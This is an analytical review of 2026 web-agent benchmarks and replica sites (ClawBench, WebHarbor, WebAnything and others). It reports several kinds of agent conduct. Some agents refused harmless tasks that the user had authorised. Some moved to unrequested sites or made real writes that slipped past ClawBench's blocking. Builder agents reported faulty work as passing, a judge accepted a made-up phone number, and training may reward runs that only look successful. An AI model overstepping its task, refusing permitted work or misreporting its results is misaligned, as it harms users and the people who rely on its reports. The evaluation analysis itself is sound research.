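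Local hosting also speeds up training. An action and the screenshot that follows it took about 1.5 seconds on the live web but 50 to 150 milliseconds on the generated sites, partly because the software skips animations and doesn't wait for the network.

Overall training became only 30–40% faster, since choosing actions and learning from the results still take time. With eight powerful graphics processors, one training step of 1,024 attempts took about 28 minutes. The speed comparison is with live sites, so it doesn't show that generated sites are faster than recordings, which also run locally.

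The fast pages may also leave the agent less prepared for live sites that load slowly.

### What MintAct used

*MintAct* (Gao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Apple project that trains single models to operate phones, desktops and websites. All five Weblica authors took part. The paper lists both the recorded and the generated sites as its web environment, but all 10,000 of its web tasks for reinforcement learning come from the generated sites. This fits the conclusion that Weblica-8B also used only generated sites for reinforcement learning.

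MintAct's specialised web model scored 39.8% on Online-Mind2Web, and the final 8B model, which also handles phones and desktops, scored 39.1%. Both are close to Weblica-8B's 39.2%. The scores confirm that training on generated sites can reach this level, but they don't help compare generated sites with recorded ones.

Small differences between the two papers' scores mean little, because the same untrained model scored 28.6% on Online-Mind2Web in Kar and colleagues' tests and 26.5% in Gao and colleagues', both with a 30-step limit.

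Gao and colleagues also compared simulated phones and desktops with real software. Coding agents built the simulations as web pages, and the real software ran in the environments of the phone benchmark AndroidWorld and the desktop benchmark OSWorld. The table shows how reinforcement learning affected the untrained model and a model already trained on example runs, including runs on real phone and desktop software.

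| Starting model | Reinforcement learning | AndroidWorld | OSWorld-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | None | 47.6% | 33.9% |
| Untrained | Simulated devices | 60.3% | 38.6% |
| Trained on examples | None | 63.8% | 42.6% |
| Trained on examples | Simulated devices | 59.8% | 39.4% |
| Trained on examples | Real software | 66.7% | 48.3% |

Training on simulated devices helped the untrained model but made the more experienced one worse at using the real software. Training on the real software improved the experienced model further, partly because the benchmarks use the same environments. Weblica has no equivalent test for websites, because its recordings reproduce real pages but not the servers behind them.

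Training on the simulated phones and desktops also raised the experienced model's score on Weblica's held-out generated sites from 57.5% to 66.4%, but its score on the live sites of Online-Mind2Web fell from 30.0% to 28.9%. An agent can therefore improve on generated websites without improving on real ones.

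## ClawBench: live sites with the final request blocked

The live-site benchmarks WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web leave out most purchases and bookings because the agent would actually be making them. ClawBench, released in April 2026, lets agents attempt such tasks on live sites and tries to block the one request that would complete each task. It has 153 tasks on 144 sites. Nearly all end in a write operation, such as ordering groceries, booking a dog walker, applying for a job or posting a review.

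### How the blocking works

Zhang and colleagues asked people which websites they use regularly and collected realistic tasks for those sites. A person does each task in a browser that records everything, and an annotator identifies the request that would commit the action. A short file stores the request's address pattern, its method and sometimes the fields it must contain. For a rental application on Zillow, for example, the file describes a POST request to a specific Zillow address.

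While the agent runs, a browser extension records its clicks and typing. A separate program, connected to the browser's debugging interface, checks every outgoing request against the pattern. When a request matches, the program saves the request's contents, blocks it from reaching the site and ends the run, so the agent never has to respond to a confirmation or an error. All other requests go through.

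Every run gets a new container, a clean browser and a new email address, and lasts at most 30 minutes. The agent can read files about a fictional user, Alex Green, including an address, a CV and a fake credit card. Zhang and colleagues describe the runs as sharing no state, but *Claw-Eval-Live* (2026), another agent benchmark, marks ClawBench as lacking isolated execution. The testing setup is isolated between runs, but the sites keep any accounts the agents open.

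### Creating a Doodle poll

In one task, the agent must create a poll on Doodle, a scheduling site, for a meeting of five people. The poll must offer four 60-minute times, and the agent must invite the other four people. The marked request is the POST request that sends the finished poll to Doodle's server.

Qwen 3.5 completed the task in about four and a half minutes. It entered the email address and title, chose 60 minutes, switched the calendar to the month view and selected times on 7, 8, 9 and 10 April. It then created a Doodle account and submitted the poll. The program recognised the submission request, saved it and blocked it.

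A matching request isn't enough to pass. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also compares the captured contents and the record of the agent's run with the task and the person's run. The agent doesn't have to follow the person's steps. If it chose 30-minute meetings, it would send its poll to the same address, but the model should fail it because the duration is wrong.

Two other models planned the same task correctly but never submitted a poll. GPT-5.4 tried to control the calendar with JavaScript, gave up and offered to use a different scheduling site. Gemini 3 Flash sent a badly formed command and repeated the same error in 125 of its 163 turns.

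### Tasks without a working block

Many tasks end in a payment, and the agent has only the fake card. Zhang and colleagues write in their software documentation that these tasks have a placeholder pattern that never matches. The order therefore goes to the site, and the purchase fails because the card is invalid.

ClawBench's walkthrough is inconsistent about whether the final request is captured. The agent has to order one Pad Thai from Uber Eats to the user's home, with the note "no peanuts". In the walkthrough, the program captures the order before it reaches Uber Eats, but the task's pattern is listed as the placeholder, which can't capture anything. The judge has to check from the recording that the agent reached the last checkout step with the right dish, quantity, address and note.

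At least 37 of the 153 released tasks have this placeholder, and some of these don't need a card. In one, the agent registers with an investment site and submits an expression of interest in a startup. Neither a blocked request nor a declined payment would stop that submission, although the site may require further checks.

The eight models in the main test passed 215 of their 1,224 runs, but the program stopped a request in only 111 of the 1,224. At least 104 successful runs, almost half, therefore ended without a captured request.

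### Testing the safety claim

Zhang and colleagues report that the program blocked the marked request in 100% of the human runs and never wrongly blocked ordinary navigation. According to an appendix, the 100% figure covers only marked requests that the person reached. The human runs are also an easy test, because the annotators used human runs to write the patterns that match these requests. Agents triggered a block on only 35 tasks, so there is no evidence of how the patterns perform with agents on the other 118.

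Zhang and colleagues also examined 177,687 requests that the program had let through and that used methods that can change data. About 57% were for advertising and tracking, and 42% were bot checks or lookups. Logins made up 0.7%, while cart changes and checks on form entries made up about 0.2% each. The remaining 464 requests contained words such as "submit", "checkout" or "payment". The researchers inspected these and found draft checkouts, payment forms loading and quote previews, but no irreversible action.

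This is reassuring about accidental orders, but a keyword search can miss a write whose URL contains none of the keywords. The audit also looked only for irreversible effects of the task, not smaller changes. Qwen 3.5 created its Doodle account on Doodle's real server. The documentation lists account creation among the actions that the program blocks, but the program blocks it only where registration is the marked request. In another task, the agent copies a public project on GitHub and adds a branch to the copy. The pattern matches only the request that adds the branch, so GitHub still creates the copy.

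One successful run is hard to reconcile with the safety claim. The task was to get car insurance quotes from Insurify, a comparison site, and the marked request sends the customer's details. Zhang and colleagues report that the request matched the pattern and the agent then reached the page of quotes. Either the program didn't stop the request, or earlier requests had already given the site enough information to produce the quotes. In both cases, Insurify probably received a fictitious driver's details.

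### Tasks that one blocked request can't make safe

Zhang and colleagues leave out read-only tasks, sites that are unavailable in the tester's region and several kinds of write. Their reasons follow from the method:

- Some account settings take effect as soon as the user moves a switch, so there is no final request to hold back.
- A payment or subscription may begin before the last step, for instance when a free trial starts as soon as the customer enters a card. Blocking the last request would be too late.
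- Some sites require a code sent to a phone or a government ID. A fictional user can't pass these checks, so the annotator may never reach the request that needs marking.
- A task may involve several irreversible writes in a row. Blocking the first ends the test early, while blocking only the last lets the others through.

The released tasks don't strictly follow these rules. They include subscribing to Crunchyroll and MasterClass. Zhang and colleagues list Crunchyroll among the sites where a verification step or missing billing details stopped agents.

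Tasks with several harmless writes cause a different problem. One task asks for a Trello board with three lists and five cards, but its blocking pattern appears to match the request that creates the board. If so, the run would end before the agent could add any lists or cards, and the judge couldn't tell whether it would have added them correctly.

### Routes that nobody marked

An agent may use a button that the annotator didn't try, such as a one-click purchase, and send the order to a different URL. The pattern then doesn't match, and the order goes through if the site accepts it. The same can happen if the site changes its request URLs after the annotation. An outdated ClawBench pattern can therefore cause a real booking, not just a wrong score as with an outdated Online-Mind2Web task.

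Agents also moved to other sites. Some that had to use Uber Eats went to DoorDash or SkipTheDishes instead. GLM-5 couldn't pass Zillow's bot check, so it opened viewit.ca, a rental site the task hadn't mentioned, and typed a search before stopping. Zhang and colleagues also describe a Zillow application that became a contact message on viewit.ca, but they don't say whether the agent sent it. The Zillow pattern couldn't have blocked such a message.

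A broader pattern covers more routes. In one task, the agent reports an online scam to the US Federal Trade Commission, and a false report would waste the agency's time. That task's pattern matches any POST request to the reporting site if the request's URL contains "api", "submit", "report" or "complaint". But a broad pattern can match an earlier request and end the run while the agent is still filling in the form.

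Blocking every unapproved write would be safer but would take much more annotation, because annotators would have to approve the many harmless POST requests that pages need to work. Restricting which sites the agent can open would be simpler, and would at least have kept GLM-5 away from viewit.ca.

### Results for eight models

All eight models used the same agent program, OpenClaw, and attempted each task once.

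| Model | Success rate | Average cost per task | Median number of browser commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% | $7.51 | 61 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 26.1% | $1.02 | 37 |
| GLM-5 | 24.2% | $0.64 | 61 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.0% | $1.55 | 60 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.3% | $1.68 | 63 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.8% | $3.34 | 39 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.5% | $1.91 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 3.3% | $0.11 | 16 |

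All eight models failed the same 68 of the 153 tasks (44%), and no task was solved by all of them. With this number of tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score has a margin of error of about 7.5 points, so its lead over Qwen 3.5 is uncertain. Running the full benchmark cost about $1,150 with Sonnet and about $98 with GLM-5.

GPT-5.4's result is a poor measure of how well it uses websites. The median number of web requests in its runs was zero, so in at least half of them it never loaded a page.

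People also judged all 153 runs from each of two models, and agreed with the model judge on 143 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's runs (93%) and 130 of GPT-5.4's (85%). For GPT-5.4, all 130 agreements were on runs that both failed. The model judge passed ten runs, people passed 13, and they disagreed on 23, so they had no passes in common. A judge that failed every GPT-5.4 run would have agreed with people more often, 92% of the time.

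For Sonnet, the same calculation gives 47 passes in common; the judge gave 51 in total and people gave 53. The judge and the agent are the same model here, but the judge was slightly stricter than people, so there is no sign of bias towards its own output.

The judge can still accept invented information. It passed a run on Make-A-Wish's site in which Sonnet had made up a phone number. In the Insurify run, Qwen 3.5 replaced the user's Toronto postcode with a New York one because the site serves only the United States. The judge passed that run too, although a real customer would have received quotes for the wrong city.

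### Later scores

Zhang and colleagues have since published results from another agent program, Hermes, on the original 153 tasks. Three models appear in both sets of results.

| Model | OpenClaw | Hermes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% | 56.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.3% | 30.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.5% | 25.5% |

Claude Opus 4.6 scored 61.4% with Hermes, the highest result on these tasks. A change of agent program is the most likely reason for gains this large, though sites may have changed between the two tests. The documentation still gives 33.3% as the top score in several places, although its results table lists a higher one.

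A second version of ClawBench has 130 newer tasks on 63 platforms and scores each run in two stages. The software first checks whether a request matched the pattern. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a language model, then checks whether the captured contents fulfil the task, so an order with the wrong delivery address fails.

A request's contents don't always show whether the agent did the task correctly. A booking request, for example, may contain an internal product number instead of the name of the item the agent chose. The lenient rule passes a request unless something in it contradicts the task, while the strict rule also fails it if the contents are ambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 sent a matching request in 54.6% of tasks and scored 44.6% under the lenient rule and 24.6% under the strict one. GPT-5.5 scored 35.4% and 18.5%, respectively. Opus 4.7's 20-point difference between the rules is more than twice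 its lead over GPT-5.5 under either rule.

GLM-5.1 scored 34.6% on these tasks with Hermes under the lenient rule and 0% with OpenClaw, where it never sent a matching request. The older GLM-5 had solved 24.2% of the original tasks with OpenClaw, so the 0% seems more likely to come from a technical fault than from a lack of ability.

Scores from other teams may not be comparable either. *Scalable Behaviour Cloning on Browser Using via Skill Distillation* (2026) tested agents on 152 ClawBench tasks and gave them written guidance for each, drawn from the scoring rules and human demonstrations. This is a reasonable way to study whether instructions help, but it is a different test from having agents find solutions on their own.

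All these models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence of what the strongest agents could do on the same tasks at the end of 2026.

### Do controlled sites overstate an agent's ability?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that strong results on existing benchmarks don't carry over to everyday writes on live sites. They point out that Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores far higher on benchmarks such as OSWorld and WebArena than on ClawBench. But ClawBench differs from those benchmarks in its sites, tasks, agent program and scoring, so the gap can't be attributed to the controlled sites alone.

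Bot defences contribute most clearly to the failures, since a run counted as failed if the agent couldn't get past them. Zhang and colleagues examined 26 of Sonnet's failed runs and found bot checks in eight. If the same share of all 102 failures involved bot checks, and Sonnet would have solved all of those tasks without them, its score would have been about 54% instead of 33%. This estimate is generous, since some of those runs would have failed for other reasons.

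The way the agents operated the browser may have made sites more likely to block them. They typed with 3 to 16 milliseconds between keys, compared with 191 to 271 for people, and did not move the mouse between clicks. A site can treat such behaviour as a sign of automation. A different agent program could type more slowly and move the mouse without any change to the model.

Seven of the 26 failed runs ended just before the final submission, which Zhang and colleagues interpret as hesitation. Their main example doesn't support this well. Sonnet had to buy a cleanser and a serum from Soko Glam, a cosmetics shop. It put both in the cart, opened the checkout and was halfway through typing the street address when the run ended. The shop's page had sent a draft order with empty address fields, and that request matched the pattern used to detect the final one. Since a match ends the run, the testing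 software probably stopped the agent while it was still working.

Early matches can't explain every case of this kind, because the program stopped a request in only 111 runs. Some agents clearly gave up. GPT-5.4 ended 85 of its 153 runs itself, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite stopped acting in 131. Zhang and colleagues also report, without giving a count, that agents refused some harmless tasks for safety reasons, even though their instructions stated that the user had authorised every action. A refusal inconveniences the user, but it doesn't show that the agent was unable to operate the site.

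The tasks also demand more of the agent. A WebArena agent normally starts logged in, while a ClawBench agent often has to register, confirm an email address and copy personal details into a long form. In five of the sampled Sonnet failures, the agent got stuck at login or registration, and in four it chose the wrong version of a product. An agent could make the same mistakes on a replica that included registration and similar products.

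Many of these distinctions don't matter to someone choosing an assistant. A person who asked Sonnet to order dinner through OpenClaw in April 2026 would have run into the same bot checks, so the low score is a useful warning about that combination of model and software. To measure how much a controlled site inflates scores, testers would have to run one agent program on the same tasks on a live site and its replica, and report blocked runs separately.

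## WebHarbor and WebAnything: rebuilding real sites with coding agents

Comparing live and controlled sites directly requires replicas of the sites that live benchmarks use. Programmers used to build such replicas by hand, as they did the 11 in REAL. In 2026 several teams gave the work to coding agents, AI systems that write, run and repair software. WebHarbor, released in November, has 153 sites and 3,518 tasks, which 57 people and their coding agents produced in about five months. WebAnything, released in October, has 244 sites and needs nobody to program or repair them individually.

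### How WebHarbor rebuilds a site

WebHarbor covers every site in WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web. Nobody can copy all of Amazon, so the tasks determine what each replica must contain. If a task is to buy a phone with a certain screen size, the Amazon replica needs a search page, product pages with specifications, a cart and a checkout, but not seller tools.

The team began with WebVoyager's own tasks for its 15 sites. The Online-Mind2Web sites needed new tasks, so contributors listed each site's main functions, a language model turned the list into possible tasks, and people revised them.

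WebHarbor's *Contributor Guide* divides the work on a site into five phases:

1. A coding agent explores the real site in a browser, downloads its images and notes its pages and controls. It then writes a working copy in Python with a small database.
2. The agent or the contributor writes 15 to 20 tasks that cover the site's main functions.
3. The agent attempts each task on the copy and adds any page, form or data that turns out to be missing.
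4. The agent removes shortcuts that give away the answers.
5. It fixes the starting data, including four user accounts with past orders and saved items, and checks that a reset restores it.

The fourth phase deals with giveaways, such as a shop that stocks only the product the task asks for. The build instructions require at least five near misses for each task, such as the right phone in the wrong colour. No more than half of the search results may meet every condition.

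These rules make guessing harder, but the guide recommends only 50 to 200 items of each main kind, while a real site has thousands. An agent can look through 200 products one by one, so the replica is a weaker test of search and filtering than the original.

### Why people still review the sites

WebHarbor reports a pilot study of 26 sites. Thirteen had visual defects, such as pictures that didn't match their descriptions, and 14 had broken or shallow interactions, such as buttons that did nothing. At least 14 of the sites, and possibly all 26, therefore had some fault.

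Coding agents often missed these faults in their own work. The guide describes search boxes that find only exact matches and checkouts that skip the usual checks on customer input. WebHarbor's website, *Evolving GUI Web Agent Environments*, adds that agents used placeholder images and produced pages that passed automated checks but failed when a person tried them.

In the full project, reviewers compared each replica with the real site, carried out every task and sent a list of defects back to the coding agent. Each site needed two or three rounds of review on average, and each round took one to two hours. The pilot shows that these reviews find many defects, but it does not show how many remain afterwards.

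According to the guide, contributors should expect to spend about one day on each site. For 153 sites, that is roughly 150 working days, plus 300 to 900 hours of review. The contributors were volunteers who could earn a place on the author list, so a company would have to pay a considerable amount for the same work. That is still little labour for 153 working sites, given that OSWorld's tasks alone took about 1,800 hours.

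### Checking the database and restoring it

One WebHarbor task uses a replica of Compass, a property site. The agent must log in, read the contact details in the account, use them to send exactly one enquiry about selling a home, and report the reference number. It must leave the profile unchanged.

When the run ends, a script compares the database with a copy saved before the agent started. It should find one new enquiry with the right details. The script rejects changes to unrelated tables, rows or fields, and any change at all in a read-only task. This catches side effects that the original WebArena and OSWorld evaluators mostly missed. The saved copy belongs to the machine's administrator account, so the agent can't look up the answer there.

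A reset copies the original database file back into place. It took 6.7 seconds on average, including data transfer and managing the machines, compared with up to a minute for a WebArena site. The time saved matters most in training: WebHarbor's main training experiment used at least 24,000 runs, so resets would have taken 400 hours of machine time at one minute each, compared with about 45 hours at 6.7 seconds.

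Contributors must also show that the restored file is identical to the original, byte for byte. The guide warns that saving the file can alter it even when no data has changed. The comparison gives testers a simple way to detect start-up code that adds or changes records.

In the team's experiments, every run had its own copy of the site, so parallel runs couldn't affect each other.

### WebAnything's separate verifier

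WebAnything gives the reviewer's job to a second AI agent. The first agent, the builder, opens the real site and records the structure, appearance and files of each page it visits. It also records the page before and after each action, so it captures a menu both closed and open. It then writes a local site from these records and tests it.

The system then freezes the code and passes it to the verifier, which works in a separate context. The verifier uses the site in a browser and compares the results with the recorded evidence and a list of required pages and functions. It can't edit the code, so it can't fix a fault and then report that everything works.

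In a copy of the design program Figma, the comment box appeared in the wrong place. The recording showed where it belonged, so the builder could correct the code. If the recording hadn't shown this, the builder would have gone back to the real site to collect the missing evidence. After any change, the system freezes the new version and the verifier checks it again.

Xie and colleagues examined 219 reports in which the builder had passed its own work. The verifier passed only 56 and failed 139. In the other 24, the real site had blocked access. Xie and colleagues found specific evidence of a defect in only 39 of the 139 failures, spread over 22 sites. In many of the others, the builder and verifier may have examined different versions or applied different checks.

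The builder and verifier ran the same kind of check on exactly the same version in only one case. The builder of a copy of Stashmedia, a media site, reported no broken images or requests to outside servers on 25 pages, but the verifier found broken images and outside requests on three archive pages. In a less closely matched case, a cookie banner covered 11 links on a copy of the accountancy body ACCA's site, although the builder had reported that every control it tested worked.

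The records therefore show that a separate check finds real faults, but they don't give a reliable rate or show how many faults both agents missed. The builder and the verifier both ran mostly on GPT-5.6 Sol, so they may well have missed some of the same faults.

### What a generated site costs

Xie and colleagues recovered the model costs for 84 sites, with a mean of $2.63 per site and a median of $1.60. The verifier accounted for about 35% of the total. These costs are lower bounds because they exclude some GPT-6 Astra calls on seven sites and the cost of running the browsers.

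The recorded costs also include unsuccessful attempts. The 84 sites belong to a group of 85, of which 59 passed the checks in use at the time, 15 ran into blocks on the real site, six failed and five have no report. Dividing the whole recorded cost among the 59 accepted sites gives $3.74 per site, still far less than the cost of a day of a programmer's time.

The total of 244 sites counts copies whose homepage address responded, including the Cohere and United Airlines copies, whose homepages were blank. Xie and colleagues looked more closely at 113 of the copies and found no confirmed problem in 70 of them. They did not review the other 131 copies this closely.

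Other systems produce sites at a similar price. *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (Chae, Park and Ritter, 2026) presents VeriEnv, in which GPT-5.2 rebuilds a site from screenshots. GPT-5.2 also writes functions for querying the site's data, which a script can use to check the agent's answer. VeriEnv has 7,400 tasks, about 50 per site.

The scripts return the same result every time, but that result can be wrong. When people checked a sample of VeriEnv's tasks, they judged 90% of the tasks possible but only 76% of the scripts correct. The usual cause of error was a faulty reset. Some sites filled their databases with new random data, while the script still expected an answer from the old data. WebHarbor's byte-for-byte check is meant to prevent this.

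*AutoWebWorld* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) starts with a site's rules instead of its pages. A language model writes a finite state machine, which lists every state the site can be in and the actions that lead from one to another. For instance, "Add to cart" might work only after the customer has chosen a size and colour. A coding agent then writes a website that follows these rules. A search program can find the shortest sequence of actions to each goal, and a browser repeats it to confirm that the site behaves as planned.

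This makes correct examples cheap, at $0.04 per complete run. But a real site such as GitHub is only a guide to style, so the result isn't a replica and can't show how well an agent would perform on GitHub itself.

| System | What the coding agent starts from | Sites | Reported cost per site |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebHarbor | The real site and a list of tasks | 153 | About one day of work, plus two to six hours of review |
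| WebAnything | Recorded pages and interactions | 244 | $2.63 or more |
| VeriEnv | Screenshots | 149 | $3.60 |
| AutoWebWorld | Generated rules, with a real site as a style guide | 29 | $3.77 |

AutoWebWorld's cost per site is the total cost of writing the rules and the code, divided by the number of sites. VeriEnv's figure includes the cost of writing the tasks, and each site took about 83 minutes. Chae and colleagues report that 39 of 136 sites failed to build, and they trained their models on the remaining 97.

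*WebArena-Infinity* (Zhou, 2026) generates sites from documents such as user manuals. The paper describes ten environments with 1,260 tasks, but WebHarbor's comparison counts 13 environments in the published release, none of which contains images. InfiniteWeb, another generator, advertises a cost of $1.93 per site.

### A closer likeness with fewer working functions

Xie and colleagues compared WebAnything with WebHarbor on the five sites they could match across both: Apple, arXiv, Cambridge Dictionary, ESPN and Hugging Face. They compared 14 pages with saved views of the originals and ran a fixed set of 30 interaction tests with the outside network cut off. The tests included searching, filling in forms and changing stored data.

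| Measure | WebAnything | WebHarbor |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel similarity | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Structural similarity of the images | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Overlap of the text | 0.85 | 0.26 |
| Planned interaction tests passed | 19 of 30 (63.3%) | 23 of 30 (76.7%) |
| Tests passed among those that could run | 19 of 20 | 23 of 23 |

A perfect copy scores 1 on all three visual measures. WebAnything's replicas looked closer to the originals, but WebHarbor's passed more of the interaction tests. Functions that were present almost always worked, and nearly all the failures were tests that couldn't run because the replica lacked the function or something blocked it.

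Three human judges, who didn't know which system had made which page, thought WebAnything's version looked closer to the original on 12 of the 14 pages and called the other two ties.

The automatic visual scores have several weaknesses. The saved originals of the Apple and ESPN pages had display faults, and without those two sites the structural similarity scores are closer, at 0.81 and 0.69. For the text comparison, the originals ran with JavaScript off and the replicas with it on. Two mostly white pages can evidently score as structurally similar whatever they contain. On one arXiv page, WebHarbor's copy displayed only a "not found" error but scored 0.655 for structural similarity, higher than the 0.631 for WebAnything's copy.

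The functional comparison is even less certain, because the systems differ by four of 30 tests. If the tests were independent, the 13-point gap would have a margin of error of about 23 points. Xie and colleagues also built one of the two systems, though this gave them no reason to favour WebHarbor in the interaction tests.

Still, neither system led on both visual and functional fidelity. This may be because WebHarbor's contributors started from tasks and kept repairing a site until every task worked, whereas WebAnything's builder started from what it could record. Five sites are too few to establish this, but either way, a tester choosing a replica should try its functions and not rely on how it looks.

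### Scores on live sites and their replicas

WebHarbor compares four agents' scores on live WebVoyager with their scores on replicas of the same 15 sites. Orchard-4B is a small open web agent.

| Agent | Live WebVoyager | WebHarbor replicas | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchard-4B | 74.1% | 78.5% | 4.4 points |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 66.4% | 76.4% | 10.0 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 55.9% | 74.7% | 18.8 points |
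| Qwen3-VL 4B | 52.6% | 62.8% | 10.2 points |

All four scored higher on the replicas than on the live sites, and they ranked in the same order. The team attributes the higher scores to the replicas having no outdated content or access restrictions. This is probably part of the explanation, since the team had found that many live tasks were blocked or outdated.

However, a single rate of blocked or outdated tasks doesn't fit the differences. To explain them, such problems would have to remove 6% of Orchard-4B's successes and 25% of GPT-5.1's. Agents differ in how often they trigger bot checks, but the replicas may also be easier in ways that help some agents more than others, perhaps because they have smaller catalogues and simpler pages.

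The live and replica scores may also come from different test conditions. The live score of 52.6% for Qwen3-VL 4B matches a figure that the paper elsewhere credits to the developers of another agent, OpenWebRL. If the live scores came from other teams' tests, the month, the network and the rules for blocked runs could all have differed. The differences of 4.4 to 18.8 points are therefore a rough measure of the gap between published live scores and replica scores, and don't show how much of that gap the replicas caused.

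The matching order is encouraging but weak evidence, because four agents would fall into the same order by chance once in 24 attempts. The replicas also separated the leading agents much less clearly, with 3.8 points between first and third place instead of 18.2. A comparison of Orchard-4B and GPT-5.1 on the replicas would therefore have been much less decisive.

### GPT-6 Astra and the limits of the test set

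WebHarbor's own test set has 306 tasks, with at most two from each site. A script checks the stored data and the final answer. Separately, an AI judge reads the record of the run, the screenshots and a written rubric, and can inspect the database and the script's verdict.

The table gives results for each model run in two ways. The GUI program lets the model use screenshots and browser actions. OpenCode is an open-source coding agent to which the team added browser tools.

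| Model | Program | Passed by script | Passed by AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | GUI | 86.7% | 95.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenCode | 83.0% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | GUI | 26.9% | 27.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenCode | 79.7% | 90.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | GUI | 26.4% | 37.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenCode | 1.0% | 1.3% |

The paper's text reports that GPT-6 Astra scored above 95% "under both measures", but in the results table only the AI judge's scores are that high. The scripts passed 86.7% of the model's runs with the GUI program. The scripts and the judge agreed on 90.3% of those runs, and the scores imply that in nearly all the disagreements, the judge passed a run that the script failed. Either the scripts rejected some good solutions or the judge overlooked some mistakes, and the paper accepts that both can happen.

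The team ran five models on the candidate tasks and kept only the tasks on which the script and an AI judge agreed in most runs. This probably removed many faulty tasks, but it also selected for agreement, so the high agreement on the final test set isn't independent evidence that the scripts are right. The filter may also have removed tasks whose results are hard to judge, such as writing a suitable message to a landlord.

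Even by the script's figure, the strongest models have little room to improve. GPT-5.5's results show why the scores need careful interpretation. With the GUI program, it did no better than the much older GPT-4.1 by the script's measure, but with OpenCode it came close to GPT-6 Astra. The poor GUI result seems more likely to come from a fault in the connection between GPT-5.5 and the GUI program than from poor web skills.

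### Training on replicas, then testing on live sites

WebHarbor's main experiment tested whether training on replicas could replace training on live sites. The team started from the same model as OpenWebRL-4B, which had been trained on 2,102 tasks across 704 live sites. They used the same learning method and reward, a verdict from GPT-4.1, but trained on 2,288 tasks across 123 replicas.

| Model | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | Live average | WebHarbor, by script | WebHarbor, by AI judge |
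|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared starting model | 60.2% | 47.0% | 53.6% | 29.1% | 35.5% |
| Trained on live sites | 74.1% | 67.0% | 70.6% | 19.7% | 25.7% |
| Trained on WebHarbor | 81.2% | 70.4% | 75.8% | 30.0% | 41.5% |

The model trained on replicas averaged 75.8% on the two live benchmarks, compared with 70.6% for the model trained on live sites. WebVoyager is the better evidence of transfer because the training set excluded all 15 of its sites. For Online-Mind2Web, the training set included replicas of most of the sites, though with different tasks.

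These results are strong evidence that some skills learned on replicas carry over to real sites, but weaker evidence that replicas are better for training. The live-benchmark scores for the other two models come from OpenWebRL's developers, who tested at a different time. All the scores also exclude invalid runs, such as those stopped by a CAPTCHA, and the excluded runs may differ between models.

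In a follow-up analysis, only 139 of Online-Mind2Web's 300 tasks produced a valid run for all three models. On the 128 of those that ask for information, the WebHarbor model beat the starting model by 15.1 points, compared with 23.4 points in the main table. The improvement is still large, but some of the 23.4-point lead may come from the choice of tasks.

On WebHarbor's own test set, training on the replicas raised the pass rate by six points over the starting model when an AI judge graded the runs, but by only 0.9 points, or about three tasks, when a script did. The script checks whether the right data changed, while the reward in training came from a model that was given the answer, the list of actions and three screenshots. The agent may have learned to produce runs that look successful more than it learned to complete the writes correctly.

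The paper reports the largest gains on tasks that involve logging in, visiting several pages or saving changes. These gains are relative to the model trained on live sites, which scored almost ten points lower on the replicas than the starting model. Much of the lead therefore comes from the live-trained model getting worse at such tasks, perhaps because its training tasks rarely included them.

On WebArena, which has no bot checks, the WebHarbor model solved only six more of the 226 tasks than the starting model did. The team trained one small model, so the results may not apply to larger ones.

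Other teams found gains too. Wu and colleagues raised the score of a 7-billion-parameter model from 5.6% to 27.4% on nine of WebVoyager's sites, which they chose because the sites rarely blocked agents. Chae and colleagues raised a 4-billion-parameter model from 13.2% to 20.5% on 220 Online-Mind2Web tasks. Xie and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model on runs from WebAnything, and it solved 31 of 91 REAL tasks, up from 22.

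That model also improved from 16.4% to 29.7% on WebArena-Verified, although its score on tasks that ask for information fell from 20.8% to 12.0%. Answers in the wrong format explain part of the low score. When Xie and colleagues ignored the format, the trained model passed 32.3% of those tasks, but they didn't rescore the untrained model that way.

Xie and colleagues also trained three models, one each on runs from WebAnything, WebHarbor and VeriEnv, with a similar number of runs for each. They then tested the models on 189 long web tasks from a benchmark called Odysseys. The WebAnything model met 10.4% of the conditions for success, the WebHarbor model 6.9% and the VeriEnv model 6.4%. Between them, the three models fully completed one task. The training data differed in tasks and number of examples as well as in sites, so this is very weak evidence about which replicas are best for training.

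### Logging in and changing data

About 32% of WebHarbor's tasks require the agent to log in, and about 36% change stored data. The agent logs in with an email address and password given in the task, as in the team's WebArena test without automatic login.

On a replica of Thumbtack, a marketplace for local services, one task is to get quotes for dealing with ants in a kitchen, hire the exterminator with the most reviews, mark the job as finished and leave a five-star review. The replica stores all of this locally, whereas doing the task on the live site would waste several people's time and publish a false review.

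While building a replica, a coding agent clicks through the real site to see how it works, so this stage lacks the write safety of the finished replica. Xie and colleagues prohibit payments, posts, deletions and changes to real accounts by default.

That restriction limits functional fidelity, because a builder that never pays for anything can't observe how the real site handles a declined card or a room that sells out during checkout. It has to infer the server's rules from the visible pages and from what the language model has learned about similar sites. The replica's behavior is therefore least certain in the final steps of a purchase or booking, where live benchmarks also provide the least evidence. WebHarbor also simplifies some features that depend heavily on live data, such as interactive maps.

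A local copy may still contact outside servers. The Stashmedia replica requested images from the internet, and one page of VeriEnv's weather site failed offline because it depended on an outside service. Cutting off the network during testing prevents harmful requests and also reveals these connections.

### Rights in copied designs

High visual fidelity depends on copying material that belongs to others. WebHarbor contains more than 200,000 image files, which contributors took from the real sites or, when they used substitutes, from public sources. The replicas also keep the companies' names and layouts, whereas REAL's replica of Amazon is called Omnizon.

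*WebHarbor* acknowledges that other people may hold rights to the designs, trademarks and images. It says that the sites are intended for research and that anyone who redistributes them should respect the licences. Chae and colleagues advise developers to clone only sites whose owners have given permission, or to use templates of their own.

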